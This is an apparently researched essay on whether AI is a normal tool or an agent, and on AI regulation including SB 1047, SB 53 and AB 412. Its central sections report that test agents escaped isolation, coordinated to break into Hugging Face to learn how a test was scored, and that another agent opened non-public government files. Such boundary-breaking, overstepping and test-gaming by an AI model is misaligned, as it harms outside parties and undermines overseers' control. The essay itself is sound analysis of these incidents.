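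In some well-known attacks on the agent view, critics deny only that AI bears responsibility. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders. A safety researcher can agree with this and still expect a system to break out of a test. Conversely, a company's brochure about its "agents" is not evidence that they have goals.

### AI as normal technology

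The most developed case for the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argues that controlling it requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

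"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. A hospital that could buy a better diagnostic program tomorrow would still have to test it, train its staff and change its procedures.

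Slow adoption is also Kapoor and Narayanan's main reason for not fearing a system that takes its instructions too literally. They imagine a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they let anything like it make important decisions. They accept that a system might behave well only until it had gained enough power, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on using AI.

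"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and compares it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already fixed, and further measurements showed that it would miss. On this view, research might similarly show that the true risk of an AI takeover is zero.

But it might also show that the risk is high. Before the measurements came in, nobody treated the uncertainty about YR4 as a reason to relax. If a risk is speculative, that is a better reason to study it than to give it a low priority.

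### Resilience

From this view of AI, Kapoor and Narayanan derive a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and capacity through research funding, transparency from developers and more technical experts in government
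- early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI
- spreading AI and power over it more widely, for example through open-weight models and several competing regulators

The first three would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Kapoor and Narayanan would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

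They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that nonproliferation fails because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and that it concentrates the market, so one flaw in a popular model could affect everyone who relies on it. They do not think legislators can compromise, because rules that might contain a superintelligence would make an ordinary technology more dangerous, and vice versa.

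In May 2026, they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that open-weight models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, so restricting access gains little time. They said governments should use that time to help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their computers. Governments could hinder bioterrorists by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop an attacker who had never used AI.

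These are good measures, and safety researchers could support nearly all of them, but they would be hard to carry out. The same essay concedes that government efforts on resilience have been "underwhelming" and that Washington is not known for this kind of coordination. A licensing rule has to work on only a handful of companies, whereas resilience depends on thousands of hospitals and small-town utilities.

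### The main replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the timetable. Its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing models that render irrelevant any argument about what AI "can't possibly" do. If they are right, hospitals' slow adoption of software offers little protection, because the important changes would happen inside AI companies.

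In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. Thompson largely accepts the economic argument, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, but thinks AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. This would justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that anyone who wants the power to block sales should specify its limits, for instance whether every new model would need approval. That demand is fair but doesn't address Thompson's point about surprises.

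*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The essay still suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be correct, because strengthening defences is even more urgent if AI is not a normal technology.

The phrase "normal technology" also appeals to people whose main concern is present harm. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicts that the phrase will catch on among legal scholars. It also notes that the argument allows for laws on deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs, so someone who calls AI normal can still want a good deal of regulation.

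### What the proofs show about parrots

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, so they can do more than copy. The proofs recombine known steps, as someone who calls AI a parrot might point out, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians, so recombining old material can evidently produce something new.

The stochastic parrots paper made the narrower claim that language models have no access to meaning, and the proofs are weaker evidence against that. A computer can check a formal proof by following rules about symbols without knowing what they stand for. A system could conceivably excel at such work and still not understand what "grief" or "water" means. But the proofs do refute the common inference that a system can't do anything new or dangerous if it only manipulates symbols.

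Some impressive demonstrations are weaker evidence than others. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines. Simple operating systems are also a common student project with many public examples, and Google had not reported checking whether its agents had copied one. An open mathematical problem is a cleaner test because there is no finished solution to copy.

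### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the proofs, which concern what AI can do, the incidents of 2026 concern what it will do without instructions. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

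On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The groups were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack.

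They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answers they needed but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before adding "Yet goal solution". Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

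This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the picture of AI as a word processor that does what its user asks. When the agents met an obstacle, they looked for ways round it, divided the work and carried on for days, which is pursuing a goal in the safety researchers' sense. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gain access and gather information that might be useful to the group. That resembles the instrumental convergence many safety researchers expect.

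But the agents were just trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". The episode is good evidence that AI systems can do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal, but much weaker evidence that they seek power over people.

People had also made the behaviour more likely by setting tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat and that developers should retire the test. Retiring it would be sensible, but customers will also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

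A breach in Australia is more troubling in this respect because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking for public information about spending on medicines. When a Medicare statistics portal did not provide it, the agent gained unauthorised access and opened non-public files.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to activity between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The company could redact any non-public information, and the investigators could not question the model mainly responsible. They had to use AI models, including one from the family that had taken part, to read much of the material. Some commenters therefore refused to call the report independent. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they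 noted it.

### Kapoor and Narayanan after the break-in

The 2025 essay relied on tests to catch badly behaved systems before anyone trusted them with important work. In July, the damage happened during the tests themselves. The essay also described an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly to collect points, and predicted that agents trained this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's account of the break-in cites the same boat as an early example of the behaviour that led to the break-in.

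Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote on 14 September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the incidents mainly a security failure. They think known methods of AI control, security measures that limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals, would have prevented the break-in. Similarly, a bank hires honest cashiers but also locks the vault. They think companies would achieve more by spending extra money on control than on making agents trustworthy, but warn that today's controls will not contain more capable agents without further research.

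They also argue that the year's events support their belief in gradual change, because rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding their actions and far from causing serious harm. This is their strongest remaining argument against a sudden takeover, but it depends on somebody noticing the agents' activity. OpenAI did not raise the alarm until 19 July, weeks after the activity had begun.

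### Did the groups change their language?

OpenAI's language changed most clearly. In 2025 it asked Washington for the "freedom to innovate". On 26 August 2026 it called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Two weeks later it asked Congress for mandatory tests.

Safety researchers made their demands more specific. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, METR asked companies to log such incidents and, in the worst cases, to investigate what had motivated the agents, preferably with independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2025 had emphasised the limits of liability, now wanted legislators to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

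*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes opposite responses from politicians. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger. They asked for a vote on their bill, which would have the federal government assess AI systems. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

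Creative unions and civil liberties groups have less reason to change their demands. The break-in did not involve anyone's voice or face, or an official's decision to refuse someone a benefit. Writers and actors had also just negotiated contracts whose AI terms run until 2030. Civil liberties groups would have more reason to change their demands if an agent exposed patients' medical records, because privacy is one of the rights they defend.

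### "The AI did it"

Calling AI an agent may give its makers an excuse. Saying that a company's agents "went rogue" can make the company sound like the victim of a natural disaster. OpenAI's phrase about actions "no human directed" is accurate, but it is also convenient for the company. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many people in computer security rejected the "rogue" account and blamed the incidents on companies' negligence.

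OpenAI's own account gives them some support. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was, and testing resumed. People also chose to assign the impossible tasks and reduce the safeguards.

The excuse works only if responsibility requires intention, and in law it often does not. A dog owner may have to pay for a bite they never wanted, and a builder who carelessly digs a trench is liable to a passer-by who falls in. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would apply the same principle to AI, so legislators would not have to decide whether AI has goals.

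Treating AI as an agent may even make it harder for a company to escape blame. A defendant in a negligence case can argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. OpenAI could hardly argue that about a second break-in after publishing a long account of how its agents evaded their restrictions. A company that insisted its product was only a tool could make that argument more easily.

Liability has weaknesses whether AI is a tool or an agent. Compensation comes too late for people who have died. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2025 that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

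### What would change people's minds

Someone who sees AI as a tool should worry more if agents kept breaking out after companies adopted the known security measures and gave the agents an easy way to abandon impossible tasks. They should worry even more if agents began hiding from people rather than from automatic scorers, or continued a task after someone told them to stop. A disaster with no smaller incidents before it would be strong evidence against the belief in gradual change.

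People who hold the agent view should worry less if incidents become rarer as models become more capable, especially if simple measures such as better isolation explain the fall. The AI Futures Project's forecast can also be tested. If AI companies spend ten years automating their research and progress still does not accelerate sharply, the project's main objection to the normal view will have proved wrong.

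People who call AI a parrot could ask for demonstrations that rule out copying, with full records that outsiders can inspect. If researchers traced most of the new proofs to obscure papers in the training data, the parrot description would regain much of its credibility.

Most of these tests require a reliable count of incidents, which outsiders do not have. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar events could go unreported even under European law. It cites an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the Australian breach in June, both of which became public only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

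## Should the law govern the model or its uses?

Two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, California nearly required developers of the largest AI models to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The requirement was in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Actors, digital rights lawyers, investors and safety researchers all wrote to legislators or the governor about it. Much of their disagreement was over whether the law should put duties on those who build a model or only punish those who use it to do harm.

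### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. Someone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model could also take on a developer's duties. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

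The developer's duties came in three stages:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent it. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
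- Afterwards, it had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents.

The shutdown rule covered only training runs and copies of the model that the developer controlled. If a hospital had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer did not have to be able to switch off the hospital's copy. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

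The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. The developer could also owe damages. A disaster would not automatically make the developer liable. A court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of its competitors.

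The bill also protected employees who warned the state about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that legislators strengthened these protections after current and former AI company employees complained that existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led somebody to report it promptly. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about the bill but said little about whistleblowers.

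### The supporters

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, and they criticised the governor's veto for different reasons in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund, a safety group, said that catastrophic threats might appear quickly and called the veto a gamble with the public's safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of a rich industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation, spoke of the consequences young people would inherit. Gandhi had earlier told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and that the bill would simply hold AI companies to standards that apply to most other products.

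According to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor began with its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. SB 1047, the bill it supported, dealt with neither. The union pointed to the bill's required tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons and called it "a measured first step". The union usually pictures AI as a copier, which gives it no reason to ask for such tests. Its argument was closer to saying that people who had already seen companies misuse AI had good reason not to trust them with something more dangerous.

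Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* reports that more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers made the distinction explicit in a letter on 24 September. They thanked Newsom for protecting artists by signing AB 2602 and AB 1836, the bills on digital replicas, and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". The signatories included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, and the president and the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA.

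The artists, who did not claim to know much about biological weapons, relied on the engineers and academics who had warned of grave threats. This was reasonable, but the experts were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

The National Organization for Women, the largest feminist group in the country, also asked the governor to sign. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that the bill was part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Distrust of those companies seems to have united the bill's supporters more than any shared idea of what AI is. Even so, one of those companies, Anthropic, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" after the legislature made some of the changes it had requested. Its requests had included removing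 a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division.

### The opponents

The critics' letters are harder to compare because the bill kept changing. EFF (2024) wrote in March about an early draft. It called its position "support if amended", but its amendments would have removed nearly everything except CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended for people who could not afford the large companies' prices. EFF agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems. It objected to criminal penalties for failing to predict the future, and worried that talk of distant catastrophes distracted from harm AI was already doing.

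EFF's other concerns followed from its view of AI as something people use to express themselves. The draft required cloud companies to keep records about certain customers for seven years and hand them to the state on request. Cloud companies also had to be able to shut models down, and EFF feared officials could use this against models that people were using lawfully. By August the bill had dropped the criminal penalties but kept the record-keeping requirement. CalCompute, the one part EFF wanted, had been reduced to a plan that would go ahead only if the legislature funded it.

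In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) repeated Marc Andreessen's argument that existing criminal law was enough. It also expected the thresholds to cover more and more start-ups, and pointed out that American export limits on "supercomputers" in the 1990s would have covered today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on computation, but a weaker one against the $100 million limit, which stays high however cheap computing becomes. Andreessen Horowitz noted that several of its start-ups had raised more than that for training, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

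The firm also predicted that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable danger in their statements to the state, so officials would learn very little from them. This seems plausible, since the leaflets sold with painkillers have a similar problem.

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, wanted legislators to turn their attention from "model development to model applications". Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked how a developer was supposed to shut down a model that strangers had already downloaded. In a friendlier letter, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI supported the bill's goals and agreed that developers and users share responsibility for safety (Mozilla, 2024). But they thought the bill would require developers to make promises that nobody could keep. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor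 cannot guarantee that no one will type a ransom note on it.

*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who compared the bill to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". Like the word processor comparison, this is a fair warning against blaming developers for everything their customers do. But a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, and the bill was about models that would help people do things they otherwise could not. Carmakers also have to meet government standards for brakes, even though nobody blames them for bank robberies.

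After the August amendments, Chamber of Progress and seven other groups asked Newsom for a veto. In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), they objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, and cited research claiming that language models posed no existential threat because they could not acquire new skills on their own. Lobbyists who normally advertise AI's power were now relying on an argument about its limits. That argument looks weaker after what AI agents did in the summer of 2026.

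The final bill had met several of the critics' objections.

| Objection to earlier drafts | Who raised it | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Executives could face perjury charges over their risk statements | Andreessen Horowitz; Chamber of Progress | Removed the perjury clause |
| Developers had to judge a model's dangers before training it | AI Alliance; Chamber of Progress | Required the assessment before release |
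| The shutdown rule might cover copies on other people's computers | AI Alliance; Andreessen Horowitz | Limited the rule to copies the developer controls |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety was too vague | Mozilla; Andreessen Horowitz | Asked for "reasonable care", a standard courts know from negligence cases |
| A new regulator would have too much freedom to change the thresholds | Mozilla; Andreessen Horowitz | Abolished the regulator but gave the power to another agency, supervised by a board |
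| Cloud companies had to collect information about customers | EFF | Kept the rule |

The remaining disagreement was mostly about principle.

### The case for regulating uses

In its letter, EFF makes the best argument against regulating models, which it took from Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackers can use a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. But a phishing email looks like any other email. It might ask the reader to click on a link before a deadline, and the harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Safety in this case is not a property of the model, because the same email can be harmless or criminal depending on how someone uses it.

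In hiring, for example, two companies might use the same chatbot to process job applications. One has it summarise each application for a recruiter, who still reads them all. The other has it score applicants out of 100 and rejects everyone below 70 without anyone reading their applications. The second company can do far more damage, even though the model is identical.

A developer could still run a useful test before release by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether the scores change. But suppose the model passes, and an employer then tells it to mark down anyone with a gap in their career. Many mothers would lose points, and the developer's test would not have caught this. The employer knows what instructions it gave, who applied and who was rejected, so it should have to check the results, tell applicants about the system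 and offer an appeal.

SB 1047 would have done nothing for these applicants, because an unfair rejection is not a "critical harm" under the bill. People concerned mainly with discrimination therefore had good reason to consider the bill irrelevant, but not to oppose it.

Regulating only the employer also has a drawback, because a thousand companies using the same biased chatbot would each have to discover the bias separately, and small ones probably wouldn't. It would be cheaper for the developer to test the chatbot once and give every customer the results.

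### The case for regulating models

Suppose a chatbot can guide someone with modest training in biology through making a virus more contagious. Andreessen Horowitz is right that this use is already a crime. But criminal law works partly through fear of punishment, and someone who wants to start an epidemic may not expect to survive it. The culprit could also live in a country that won't extradite them, and a trial would come too late for the victims. The developer can find out what the model is capable of before releasing it.

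The phishing argument applies here too, up to a point. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about how a virus spreads, and the model cannot identify who is asking. But a refusal here would prevent much less harmless work. Hundreds of millions of people need help with emails, while very few need detailed help making a virus more contagious, and a developer could give known laboratories access to a less restricted version. So even if danger always depends on context, it can make sense to restrict a model where hardly any of the contexts are innocent.

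SB 1047 tried to address the objection that terrorists can already find dangerous information in a library. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would have had to compare what people can do with the model and what they can do with a search engine. That is the right comparison, but the wording doesn't settle how to treat a model that reveals no secrets. Such a model might still be dangerous because it can pick the right twenty papers out of thousands and explain why an experiment failed. A court would have had to decide whether that kind of help counts as information.

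Screening DNA orders, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would help to stop an epidemic. But screening can miss an order, which is a reason to test the model as well.

The two examples suggest that the law should focus on uses when the user knows more than the developer and a court can repair the harm afterwards, and on models when neither is true. Most disputes will fall in between. For example, if a model helps criminals empty bank accounts, courts can partly repair the damage, at least until the sums become very large.

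Both examples also depend on a person deciding to use the model for something. In the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody had asked for an attack, so there was no customer misuse to punish. Legislators could treat OpenAI as the user, since its staff were running the test, but a law written that way would put duties on a developer before release, which the opponents of SB 1047 wanted to avoid.

### The veto

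Newsom seems to have been undecided until late. About a week before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Many people on both sides had contacted him, and the sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September asking him to sign.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main objections. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

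These objections conflict. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more models, but the second objection is a reason to regulate fewer models and more uses. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The first objection is stronger. A program trained only on biological data could cost far less than $100 million and still be more useful to a terrorist than a huge chatbot. The bill's whistleblower protections would have covered such a program, but its tests would not. Legislators could sensibly have added a second way for a model to qualify, based on what it can do, as the EU's law allows.

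The second objection fits the hiring example well but fits the virus example badly. A terrorist may use a chatbot in a bedroom, with no sensitive data and no critical decision in the usual sense. Asking whether a system is in a high-risk setting is a good way to find biased welfare software, but it would miss a chatbot used this way.

Newsom did not accept the lobbyists' claim that the danger was imaginary. He wrote that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted such a law to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. That was reasonable, but the companies held much of that evidence, and SB 1047 would have made them publish some of it.

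### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It still put duties on the developers of large models rather than regulating uses. The main change was that developers had to describe how they would prevent harm, instead of being required to prevent it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
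| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | All of a developer's employees, and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of computing power, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
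| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $1 million. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan. This gives the plans some force, but a cautious lawyer then has a reason to promise as little as possible in them.

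The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to remove the ban and bring the rest close to California's law. The agreed version kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office to oversee the developers.

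Several participants changed position. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be weakened before giving it lukewarm approval, then endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but by 2026 was asking California for stronger rules. Andreessen Horowitz now accepts a national transparency standard for models. The Service Employees International Union supported both California bills, as did groups that campaign against the power of technology companies, including Tech Oversight California. Tech Oversight California signed a letter, reported by StateScoop, that cited regulators' failure to act on social media.

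SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, so a company could oppose SB 1047 in 2024 and support SB 53 in 2025 without changing its mind about whether the law should govern models or their uses. OpenAI's later request for mandatory tests is better evidence of a change, because those tests would go further than SB 53 and in some ways further than SB 1047.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but outsiders can still say little about how well it works. Developers report incidents confidentially to the state's emergency services office, which is not due to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

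The summer's break-in is the best available test of SB 53, and the law does poorly. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this clearly made a critical harm more likely. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but METR and Redwood Research found that these agents rarely tried to hide from people. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the break-in.

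The company published its account anyway, and the victim of the attack could have gone public. A developer whose agents misbehaved only on its own computers could more easily keep the incident quiet.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were being evaluated. The bill's tests and its ban on unreasonable risks applied before a developer released a model or put it to practical use, and it exempted models that the developer was only training or evaluating. The duties that began before training, including those on security and shutdown, would still have applied. An auditor might also have asked why testing resumed in July after staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May. The company might not have listened, but SB 53 does not require anyone to raise such questions.

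## Which demands help and which hinder the prevention of catastrophe

Outside audits, which SB 53 left out, would help prevent a catastrophe because their supporters designed them to. The effects of most other demands are harder to judge, since the people making them usually have other goals.

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least four ways. Criminals or a hostile state could use it to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. A system could escape its developer's control. Institutions could come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody would dare to overrule it. A government or company with far better AI than anyone else could use it to take power permanently. A rule that helps prevent one of these can make another more likely. For example, a rule that lets officials keep a dangerous model away from criminals can also let them reserve it for their own use.

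Whether a demand helps or hinders the prevention of catastrophe does not determine whether it is fair. An illustrator, for example, may deserve payment for her work even if paying her does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

### AB 412 and training data

Creative unions want developers to get consent before training on people's work, but in California they recently asked for much less. The bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told other legislators that it "doesn't require developers to compensate copyright owners", according to CalMatters.

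Under the 11 June version of the bill, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a copyright owner would send the developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of the works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped or resized copies, and send back a list of what it found. If the developer didn't, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual losses if they were higher, and each day of delay would count as a new violation. Bauer-Kahan later agreed to give developers 30 days' warning before a lawsuit so that they could correct the violation.

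SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill with groups representing voice actors and concept artists. California already makes developers publish a general summary of their training data, but an artist who wants to know whether it included a particular picture has to sue, which many cannot afford. An artist who sues over a suspiciously similar AI image must also show that the developer had access to the original, which is hard if few people have seen it. The Concept Art Association argued that developers would benefit too, because they could prove that a work was not in their data or offer to pay for it.

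EFF (2026) wrote to the state senate on 1 June to oppose the 28 May version of the bill. It called the bill's demands "effectively impossible" because the US Copyright Office has no list that a computer can check against billions of web pages. A single photo-sharing site may contain both registered and unregistered pictures. EFF expected large companies to cope with this better than independent programmers. It also thought the bill unnecessary, since copyright owners had already brought more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies.

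The June revision dealt with much of the first objection by requiring developers to look only for works whose owners had asked about them. Some of these would still be hard to find, because a registration number doesn't show what a picture looks like and the bill did not require owners to send a copy good enough to train on. A thumbnail might be enough to find a picture, but Masnick and Mullin point out in *ab 412* that software companies can register code without revealing it to the public.

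The revision also limited the bill to models available for commercial use and required developers to search only the records they kept. A programmer who adapted somebody else's free model would therefore not have to search the trillions of words it was trained on. But limiting the search to kept records also gave developers a reason to delete their training data. The hundred lawsuits show that some copyright owners can afford to sue, but most illustrators have less money than the Authors Guild and may not be able to.

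AB 412 passed the Assembly 45 to 16 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 12 to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it on 13 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*), so it did not become law.

The bill would have done almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because only copyright owners could ask questions. A developer that can search its training data for a cartoon could also search it for instructions on making nerve gas, or for questions from the safety tests its model later passed. Such searches would help an auditor, but a safety law could require them directly.

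### Would dearer data slow down dangerous AI?

A duty to pay for training data could matter more than a duty to disclose, because it might make training too expensive. On a forum for people worried about AI, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* proposed funding artists' lawsuits, much as the investor Peter Thiel secretly funded the lawsuit that bankrupted the website Gawker. Developers would then have less data and build weaker models. A reply in *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?* argued that lawsuits hardly slow AI down and may slightly speed it up, by encouraging work on simulated data. It cited AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which became stronger by playing only against itself.

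The Anthropic settlement, which a federal judge approved on 20 July 2026, gives some idea of the prices involved. The $1.5 billion deal pays about $3,000 for each book, AP (2026) reported. It covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70 per cent of each award.

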